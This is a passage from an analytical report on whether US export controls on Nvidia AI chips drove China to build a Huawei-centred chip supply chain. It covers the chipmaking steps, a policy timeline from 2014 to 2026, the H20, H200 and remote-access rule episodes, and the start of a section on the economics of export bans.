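# Did US export controls on Nvidia chips push China to build its own AI chip supply chain around Huawei?

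## The claim and the technical background

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's supply. Huawei, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs a rival line called Ascend, which has become China's leading substitute for Nvidia's chips. Many people conclude that China built its own chips because Washington cut it off. The engineering professor Kumar (2025) made the strong form of this claim in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, under a headline that the controls "only pushed it to build its own AI machine". Longer versions add that Huawei runs this machine from end to end and that China can now sell it abroad.

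That is five claims in one, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The controls caused China's effort to build AI chips.
2. The supply chain is domestic, meaning that Chinese firms carry out its steps, whoever owns them.
3. The chain is vertically integrated, meaning that one firm or closely tied group controls several of the steps.
4. Huawei leads it.
5. Its products are an alternative to Nvidia's that China can export.

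A domestic supply chain need not be vertically integrated. If Huawei designs a processor, the Shanghai foundry SMIC manufactures it and the memory maker CXMT supplies the memory, with no common owner, the chain is domestic but not vertically integrated. A firm that owned its factories but filled them with Dutch and American machines would have the opposite arrangement. China's actual chain seems to lie somewhere between the two. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Beijing reportedly built a chip self-reliance programme in March 2023 around Huawei, SMIC and two toolmakers, AMEC and Naura, with Huawei as the effective leader. *任正非紐時專訪 稱「大陸晶片超越美是時間問題」*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, likewise describes a Huawei that designs chips and brings together manufacturers, toolmakers and suppliers. Coordinating suppliers gives a company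 less power than controlling them, though the difference may be small for a dominant customer with state backing.

The fifth claim also has two parts, one about China and one about markets abroad. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new recruits that the company's goal in computing is "to become Nvidia". Huawei could reach that goal in China, where buyers struggle to obtain Nvidia's best chips, and still lose to Nvidia in every country where buyers can order them freely.

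### What "pushed" could mean

The controls may have started China's effort to build its own AI chips, in which case China would have no serious AI chips without them. They may have sped up an effort already under way. Or they may have led Chinese companies that would have kept ordering from Nvidia to order from Huawei instead, even if Chinese chip development went no faster.

All three readings compare what happened with what would have happened without the controls. For "started", the comparison is fairly easy, because a serious programme from before the controls is enough to disprove the claim. "Sped up" is much harder to test. OpenAI released ChatGPT within two months of the October 2022 rules, and Chinese demand for AI chips would have soared in any case, so a before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of the AI boom to the controls. Testing "moved demand" requires knowing what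 Chinese firms would have bought had Nvidia been free to sell, which is hard to establish because Beijing presses them to buy Chinese chips. Even after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip from the generation before its current ones, the Chinese government discouraged purchases, according to Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

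It is also unclear whether the controls helped or hurt Huawei overall. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes a counterfactual in which SMIC buys its first top-end lithography machine in 2019, as it would have without American pressure on the Netherlands, and many more afterwards. In that scenario, SMIC probably becomes the largest maker of advanced AI chips after Taiwan's TSMC. This is conjecture, and it assumes that SMIC would have mastered the machines and that Beijing would have paid for them. But it illustrates that "the controls" are at least two policies. Keeping Nvidia's chips from Chinese buyers raises demand for Huawei's, while keeping chipmaking tools from SMIC lowers the number of chips Huawei can deliver. The chip controls could therefore have pushed Huawei forward while the tool controls held it back.

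### The main positions

Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of the view that the controls backfired. He co-founded Nvidia and led it for 33 years until he resigned in November 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, quotes him telling reporters in Taipei that the controls gave Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support to accelerate their development". In 2026 he said the policy had "already largely backfired". According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*, Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, and conceding a market of that size made little strategic sense. In that context, his 2026 remark is mostly about lost sales. Huang had an obvious commercial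 interest in this view, but Daniel Castro, an analyst writing in Tech Policy Press, also holds that the controls helped convince Chinese officials and firms that self-sufficiency was no longer optional, with Huawei the main beneficiary.

Chinese state media agree. In November 2026 the state-run Global Times argued that the controls had "accelerated" the building of an AI industry able to stand on its own. It explains this as a cycle in which the AI boom brings Chinese chipmakers revenue, which they spend on research. That cycle needs a big market, and it needs export controls only to the extent that they keep Nvidia out. Huawei's leaders go further. TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* quotes the chairman, Xu Zhijun, as saying that "if it weren't for the United States forcing our country", the company could not have done what it did. *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on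 Trump* (Stan 2026) recounts that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, asked the *New York Times* to pass on his thanks to Donald Trump. But Ren was thanking Trump for the campaign against Huawei in his first term, years before the restrictions on Nvidia's chips, so this is poor evidence about the later policy. And in February 2025 Ren told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that his own worries about the damage from the controls had eased, which implies that he had thought them damaging.

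Other analysts look at Huawei and see the controls working. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because SMIC cannot buy the tools to make better chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. These comparisons measure the gap between the two companies well, but they don't show whether Huawei makes more or fewer chips than it would have without the controls. To conclude that it makes fewer, McGuire must assume that SMIC would have done better with free access to foreign tools. The future gap also depends on how well Chinese chipmakers do. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds model strict enforcement and find that by 2030 the United States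 would have 17 times the computing power available to Chinese firms if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly, but only 5 times if it expands fast.

Others say Beijing had chosen self-reliance anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that a Chinese state plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as early as 2006, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls. Geopolitical Monitor notes that the Made in China 2025 plan set self-reliance targets in 2015, and FDD (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours the controls, quotes further chip goals from the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025. Gregory Allen takes the argument furthest in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He writes that Huawei had an advanced AI chip lined up for production at TSMC in 2020,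 just as Beijing was ordering government agencies to drop foreign technology, and that American sanctions stopped it. On his account, the early measures protected Nvidia from a Chinese competitor.

Shivakumar and his co-authors accept that China's effort began long before the controls, but they still give the controls a large role. They write that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, and the companies mostly declined because foreign chips were better. The controls then made the companies afraid of losing the foreign supply altogether. If that is right, the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to do what Beijing had long wanted.

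### How an AI chip comes to exist

Whether a chain is domestic depends on each of its steps, so the steps matter.

**Design.** Engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors, many of them in units that multiply and add numbers. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Ascend chips, and Allen judges that its designs have long been strong. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, the leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). Huawei also used TSMC until sanctions forced it towards SMIC.

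**Lithography and process node.** The foundry builds transistors in layers on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it projects a pattern of light onto the surface, then etches material away or deposits more. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes a single layer several times to print finer features, which is slow and costly and creates more chances for error. A process node is a manufacturing generation. Its name, such as "7 nm", doesn't give the exact length of any part of the chip, so transistor density is more informative. By Epoch AI's figures, SMIC's leading process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the TSMC process for Nvidia's upcoming Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC also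 lacks equipment other than lithography machines. Allen's sources told him that its expansion had stalled because it lacked American etching, deposition and inspection tools.

**Yield.** A foundry cuts each wafer into rectangles of silicon called dies, and the yield is the share that work. If defects land at random with an average density D, the chance that a die of area A has none is e^(−D×A), so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Allen's sources put SMIC's yield in early 2025 at about 20% for the Ascend 910B's die, which measures 666 square millimetres. About 80 such dies fit on a wafer, so about 16 worked fully, which implies roughly 0.24 defects per square centimetre. At the same density, a 400-square-millimetre die would have a yield near 38%. About 143 of these fit on a wafer, so about 54 would work, giving the foundry twice the area of good silicon. Epoch AI thinks this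 is probably why Huawei cut its dies to about 400 square millimetres in the Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026. Real yields are higher than the formula predicts, since a maker can sometimes switch off the broken part of a die and sell the rest, as Nvidia does.

**High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is a vertical stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Ordinary memory chips on a circuit board are too slow to supply data as fast as the processor can compute. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are major suppliers of HBM, while CXMT and the smaller XMC are only now scaling up production in China. According to Geopolitical Monitor, a Chinese processor that uses imported memory replaces one choke point with another.

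**Packaging.** A single die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so designers put several on a base called an interposer, which carries the wiring between them and the HBM. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's 910C joins two 910B dies. Packaging mistakes are expensive because they ruin working parts, and Allen's sources said only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging.

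**Cluster network.** Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's data. Nvidia links 72 Blackwell chips in a rack so that every chip can reach every other at full speed. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, with 384 in its CloudMatrix system and 8,192 in its coming SuperPoD. At that scale Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so performance depends on keeping heavy traffic between nearby chips.

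**Software.** Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a software layer called CUDA and Huawei's through one called CANN, which is newer and much less polished. Switching between them requires rewriting and retuning a lot of code. Allen notes that when Google moved its own AI work off Nvidia's ecosystem, the shift took two to three years to bring benefits, even though Google had its own chips and a very large budget.

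### Reading a chip's numbers

Chipmakers advertise speed in PFLOPS, or quadrillions of arithmetic operations per second. The speed depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move, so a chip typically does about twice as many operations each time the number of bits halves. The Ascend 950 reaches 1 PFLOPS at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, reaches roughly 2 PFLOPS at FP8. Comparing the Ascend's FP4 figure with the H100's FP8 figure makes the chips look equal, but the Ascend is only about half as fast at FP8.

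American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which accounts for number format by multiplying the rate of operations by the number of bits in the format. Analysts use the same measure to add up different chips, counting a chip with half the TPP of an H100 as half an "H100-equivalent". This measure leaves out memory, networking and software, all of which affect how much of the advertised speed a user gets.

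Memory is measured separately, by its bandwidth in terabytes per second. A language model first reads the user's prompt, a stage called prefill that requires a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's stored values from memory again. If those values take up 100 gigabytes, a chip with 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth can read them at most 40 times a second, and one with 1.6 at most 16 times, however fast either chip does arithmetic. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with these bandwidths. The 950PR, at 1.6, is for prefill and probably doesn't use HBM, while the 950DT, at 4, uses HBM, which is scarce.

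How Huawei's 950DT compares with Nvidia's B300 can depend on the measure. Assuming prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, Epoch AI finds that the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Dated documents show what came first. A funded Chinese programme from before 2022 rules out the 2022 controls as the start of the effort, but a plan can't show how far the programme would have got without them. Economic models and statistical studies most directly address what would have happened without the controls. They usually compare firms affected by the controls with similar firms that weren't, so their reliability depends on how well the firms are matched. Teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and identify who made its parts, help show whether the supply chain is domestic. Each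 teardown describes chips from a particular moment, and the maker may since have used up a stockpile of foreign parts.

Production estimates indicate the scale of the effort but vary widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 AI chips and Epoch AI put it at 800,000. Performance measurements and energy accounts help show whether Ascend systems can do the work of Nvidia's and how much electricity they need to do it. Sales figures record what Chinese customers bought, but not whether they bought it because of an American ban, an order from Beijing or a preference for Huawei, so they fit all three meanings of "pushed" equally well. Export cases bear on the claim that China can sell its chips abroad, and it matters in each case whether the buyer could have bought Nvidia's instead.

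## The documentary record: US controls and China's chip policy in order

The Chinese government began funding a domestic chip industry on a large scale in 2014, eight years before the United States first limited sales of AI chips to China. Between those dates, the United States also imposed sanctions on Huawei, a separate policy with a different target. People who argue about "the controls" often treat the two policies as one.

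| Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Chip industry guideline (June); first round of the national chip fund (September) | |
| 2015 | Made in China 2025 (May) | |
| 2017 | Ministry sets a 2020 performance target for AI training chips (December) | |
| 2018 | Huawei announces the Ascend 310 and 910 (October) | Temporary ban on supplying ZTE (April) |
| 2019 | Huawei releases the Ascend 910 (August); second round of the fund (October) | Huawei joins the Entity List (May) |
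| 2020 | | Rule cutting Huawei off from TSMC (May); SMIC joins the Entity List (December) |
| 2022 | | First limits on AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools (October) |
| 2023 | Reported self-reliance programme around Huawei (March) | Tighter chip limits (October) |
| 2024 | Third round of the fund (May); officials urge firms to avoid the H20 (September); minerals ban (December) | Limits on HBM and more tools (December) |
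| 2025 | Regulator summons Nvidia over the H20 (July); ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres (November) | H20 ban (April) and reversal (July); Trump allows H200 sales (December) |
| 2026 | Limits on H200 imports; first mainland deliveries (August) | Case-by-case H200 licences (January); rule on remote access (November) |

### China's plans before 2022

In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a guideline for the chip industry that set targets of volume production at the 16 and 14 nm nodes by 2020 and a supply chain whose main parts matched the world's best by 2030. That September the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which buys shares in chip companies with mostly state money. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in October 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in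 May 2024. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan issued in May 2015, set targets for Chinese suppliers to provide 40% of core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025, across many industries, including chips. SMIC, which the fund backed, began making 14 nm chips in late 2019, about on the guideline's schedule.

In December 2017, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a target specifically for AI chips. Its three-year action plan for AI called for a Chinese data-centre chip that could train neural networks at 128 trillion FP16 operations a second by 2020, about the speed of Nvidia's best chip at the time. Huawei announced the Ascend 910 and the smaller Ascend 310 in October 2018, and released the 910 in August 2019 with a speed of 256 trillion operations a second. Among other Chinese companies, the search company Baidu announced an AI chip called Kunlun in 2018,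 Alibaba showed its Hanguang 800 in 2019, and the start-up Cambricon had been designing AI processors since 2016.

So the October 2022 rules can't have started China's effort to design AI chips. But foreign foundries made these early products. TSMC manufactured the Ascend 910 on one of its newest processes, using EUV machines that SMIC has never had. In 2019 Huawei designed the Ascend and relied on a foreign foundry to make it, much as Nvidia did with its own chips. The big Chinese internet companies, which had the money to spend, mostly kept buying from Nvidia.

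### The sanctions on Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms maker that had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks, and it recovered only because the Trump administration lifted the ban that summer. In May 2019 Commerce added Huawei to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The stated reason was Huawei's alleged breach of sanctions on Iran, not AI chips.

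The listing covered only American goods and foreign goods with a large enough American share, so it usually did not cover chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. In May 2020 Commerce closed this gap with a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products that foreign factories make with certain American tools or software. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and shipped its last Huawei chips in mid-September. In December 2020 Commerce also put SMIC on the Entity List, with the tightest restrictions on equipment for nodes of 10 nm and below.

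These steps cut Huawei off from the manufacturer of its Ascend chips but did not restrict Nvidia, which could sell its best AI chips to most Chinese customers until the autumn of 2022. Huawei needed a Chinese foundry from September 2020, and would have needed one even if the US had never limited Nvidia's sales. The move of Ascend production from Taiwan to SMIC is probably the most concrete evidence for the claim that America forced China to build its own supply chain, but it resulted from the sanctions on Huawei, which came two years before the chip rules. Those sanctions may also have slowed Huawei down, as Gregory Allen of CSIS argues. A sanction can push production home and still leave the company with fewer and worse chips.

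### The limits on Nvidia's chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued a rule on 7 October 2022 that was the biggest shift in decades in American policy on technology exports to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. BIS later said the rule was meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced computing chips and to make them. It therefore cut off Huawei's potential customers from Nvidia's best products and Huawei's potential suppliers from American tools.

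BIS decides which chips the limits cover mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. Advertised speeds already count both, so an H100, at 1,979 trillion 8-bit (FP8) operations per second, has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

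The October 2022 rule covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its chips' processing performance, slowed their links to other chips, and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule. It dropped the link-speed test and added thresholds for performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon, so that sellers couldn't get round the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier of limits began.

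The H20 was better than its TPP suggests because it kept 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which matters most when a model is generating text. In December 2024, BIS issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a law firm's guide, notes that this rule controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time and interprets the change as an attempt to prevent loopholes. The rule limits sales of HBM as a separate component, so it mostly hurts Chinese designers such as Huawei, which need to buy the memory and attach it to their own processors. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and packaging firms, after TSMC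 silicon was found inside a Huawei processor.

### The H20, 2025

In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and sales stopped at once. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Because the chip went from legal to illegal and back within about three months, the episode is a rough test of whether Chinese buyers return when Washington reopens a market.

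Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover. The company reported selling $4.6 billion of the chips in the quarter to 27 April 2025, before the US ban took hold, and about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October. Beijing had intervened by then. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Officials then pressed companies not to buy it, and in September the regulator told large internet firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. By November the government had told state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips.

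Several factors make this test hard to interpret. Washington was slow to put the 15% arrangement into legal form, which accounts for some of the missing sales. The H20 was a weak chip by late 2025, so China gave up less by refusing it than it would have by refusing a good one. Huawei's chips had also improved in the meantime, and the two countries were in the middle of a tariff war.

Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 in September 2024, seven months before the American ban. Judging by the $4.6 billion, the companies largely ignored them. Similar pressure worked after the ban, perhaps because Beijing pressed harder, or because companies no longer thought it was worth angering regulators to buy chips that Washington could cut off overnight.

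### The H200, 2026

The H200 was a stronger test because it was a chip worth having, with a TPP nearly seven times the H20's. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into law. Until then, BIS had presumed it would refuse any licence for such a chip. Now it would consider each application on its merits if the chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold of 4,800, and AMD's MI325X falls just under it at about 20,900.

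To sell the chips to China, an exporter had to certify that the sale would delay no American order, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what American customers received. Chinese buyers had to screen the people who used the chips remotely. An independent laboratory had to test samples in the United States, so chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan would pass through the country on the way to China. This route allowed the US government to collect a 25% tariff on eligible chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

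The US approved licences for Chinese companies to buy nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee data that Reuters reported in November. That is more chips than Huawei made in all of 2025, even on Epoch AI's higher estimate of 800,000, and the H200 is more powerful than any Ascend chip of that year.

Few H200s reached the mainland. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in mid-July as negligible, though the number of licensed buyers was growing. In August Nvidia told the US securities regulator that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing began letting some in that month, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally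 reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. American licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 H200s, but China's terms required most of those to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but it lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

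AsiaOne reports that by November around 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each, a tenth of their reported allowance. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said that it was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included none, but gave no reason.

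These figures are hard to reconcile. Financial Express (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers every licensed Hopper product, not just the H200. Even if it were all from H200s, 600,000 chips would average $4,000 each, a small fraction of what one costs. Unless the count is too high, Nvidia must have booked most of the Hong Kong stock in another quarter or not booked it yet. The $2.4 billion is therefore a poor guide to how many chips Chinese firms wanted, and the Hong Kong stock is a slightly better one.

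By this point Washington was allowing the sale of the chips and Beijing was rationing them, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power and buying what they could. This might seem to vindicate Jensen Huang's view that the controls had lost the market for good, but his opponents can cite it too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January that China was "determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another" and that selling it chips would only help it in the years while it did so. Beijing's restrictions fit the first claim well, but the second went untested because most of the chips never entered China.

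Neither man's account explains why Beijing let any of the chips in. The most likely reason is that it wanted enough Nvidia chips to keep the leading AI companies competitive, but few enough that they would still have to buy Chinese ones. Such a policy uses Nvidia as a stopgap and would make sense even without American controls. It would probably be looser without them, though, because a government that trusted its supplier would have less reason to hold 600,000 chips at the border.

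### The rule on remote access

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres abroad. In October 2023 BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether that included renting out computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Most of the industry took that advice to mean such rentals were allowed.

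On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop it, effective three days later. It requires a licence when a party knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China more than 12 million TPP of computing access. The same applies to Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure of 750 H100s or H200s, which have the same TPP. With the newer B200, at about 36,000 TPP, it takes only 333 chips, fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A company can run a modest service on that many chips but can't train a leading model, which takes tens of thousands.

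Splitting work between sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads. An operator that already has the chips also needs permission if it later starts to offer this kind of access, according to The National Law Review (2026). Operators that were already offering it have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempts systems used only for commercial recommendations, such as videos or products, if the company files a notice. It is unsettled whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. The National Law Review describes it as applying to access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) writes "companies" and lists the threshold and the method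 of adding up capacity among the main issues for public comment. If customers are counted together, a data centre could quickly reach the threshold of 760 H100s.

BIS also maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks this claim. The agency had supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. The press release from BIS (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government.

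The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS regards as places from which chips are likely to be diverted to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it sent and to whom. The rule tightens the checks on foundries too. Since January 2025 a foundry has had to presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless their designer has approval or authorisation, or there is acceptable evidence about the finished chip. The November rule removes some of these exceptions for designers with a location or parent in China, in other countries of concern or in the five newly restricted countries. Huawei had already lost access to TSMC in 2020, so the tighter checks mainly affect its Chinese competitors, some of which still hoped to use TSMC or Samsung.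 They may now have to compete with Huawei for capacity on the same SMIC production lines.

Sellers of Nvidia chips have gone further than BIS asked. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report that sellers have told specialist cloud providers to drop all Chinese customers if they want more chips, even if only part of a provider's capacity goes to China.

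The rule quickly affected Chinese orders. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that cites four people familiar with the plans. Tencent had meant to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia in 2027 and is considering moving as much as half. Huawei is likely to remain its largest domestic supplier, but more may also go to Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before they settle the amounts. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the rule, "It sets everyone back in China."

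The November 2026 episode is a better case of American rules moving demand than the H20 or the H200. In those earlier episodes, Washington allowed sales and Beijing blocked them. In November 2026 only Washington acted, and within weeks three of China's richest technology companies were revising their budgets. Investors expected demand to shift. On 17 November SMIC's shares rose by up to 9% while those of the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

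### Beijing's replies

China has mostly aimed its countermeasures at goods other than chips. When the US issued its December 2024 rule on HBM and chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in semiconductors and weapons. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%. In April 2025, during the tariff war, China added controls on seven rare earths. In October it widened them and claimed authority over some foreign-made goods that contain Chinese rare earths. Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025) compares this with the American foreign direct product rule, which the US had used to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

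After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that month, Beijing suspended the minerals ban and the October controls. Under the resulting informal bargain, Washington held back new technology limits and China allowed mineral exports. The November 2026 rule strained this bargain but has not ended it so far. On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, as The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that the new date falls close to the end of the wider trade truce on 10 January. Beijing may be keeping the minerals ban, its strongest leverage, for the truce negotiations.

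China has also started to restrict exports of its own AI technology. In October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technology fields, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that Chinese firms need permission to export or cannot export at all, according to The National Law Review's *China's Ministry of Commerce Releases Draft Provisions Targeting Foreign Entities* (2026). Registration before export became compulsory immediately.

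American policy may loosen again. Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, with Trump's help, 11 days after announcing his resignation. On 1 December Huang told Congress in written remarks that a total ban on sales would push China to build up its own industry. Trump made the same argument on 20 November, as quoted in WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026): "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." He added that he wanted China to get only older chips and would accept it getting none. That same week he suggested that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they were no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

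### Aim, pace and demand

China has aimed to make its own chips since at least 2014, and AI chips in particular since at least 2017, so the 2022 US rules can't have caused either aim. It is harder to tell whether the rules made China move faster. Several of Beijing's strongest measures came after October 2022: the reported programme around Huawei in March 2023, the largest round of the chip fund in 2024, the advice against the H20 that September, and the ban in state-funded data centres a year later. This timing suggests a government in a hurry, but the AI boom in the same years would have made any government want more AI chips. The chip fund doesn't settle the question, because each round was bigger than the one before, three rounds are too few to show a break in the trend, and the fund pays for chips of all kinds.

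Companies' actions are more telling than Beijing's plans, which had existed for years while companies mostly kept buying from foreign suppliers. Huawei left TSMC in 2020 because American law forced it to. Buyers largely ignored Beijing's advice on the H20 until Washington had shown that it could cut them off. Tencent began moving its budget within weeks of the November rule. In each case, an American measure led Chinese companies to do something Beijing had wanted but had failed to bring about. This supports the view of Shivakumar and his co-authors at CSIS that the controls gave companies a commercial motive to pursue what had been an official ambition.

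Washington can undo some controls more easily than others. It reopened the H20 and H200 trade by changing its licensing policy, but sales still fell far short of what the licences allowed because Beijing was by then limiting purchases itself. A Chinese import policy adopted in response to an American ban can outlast the ban. The H200 episode is therefore weak evidence of what Beijing would have done if Nvidia had always been free to sell, because Chinese officials turned the chips away in 2026 after four years of American restrictions.

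By December 2026, budget plans showed American policy both raising demand for Huawei's chips and restricting their supply. Reuters' sources expected billions of dollars to move to Chinese chipmakers, but said Chinese factories could not make enough chips to meet the demand.

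## Economic theory and statistical studies of export controls

One economic theory treats an export ban as protection for local suppliers, which fits the extra demand for Huawei's chips. Another treats a ban as the loss of inputs that local producers need, which fits the restricted supply. Both effects can occur at once, so the dispute over the controls is mostly about which is larger.

### A ban as protection

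The first theory resembles the old case for tariffs that shelter young industries. It has four steps:

1. The ban removes a foreign product, or makes buyers afraid of losing it.
2. Buyers turn to local suppliers whose products they had rejected as worse.
3. Those suppliers sell more, which spreads their fixed costs, gives them practice and pays for research.
4. Researchers work on the missing product because it now has a market.

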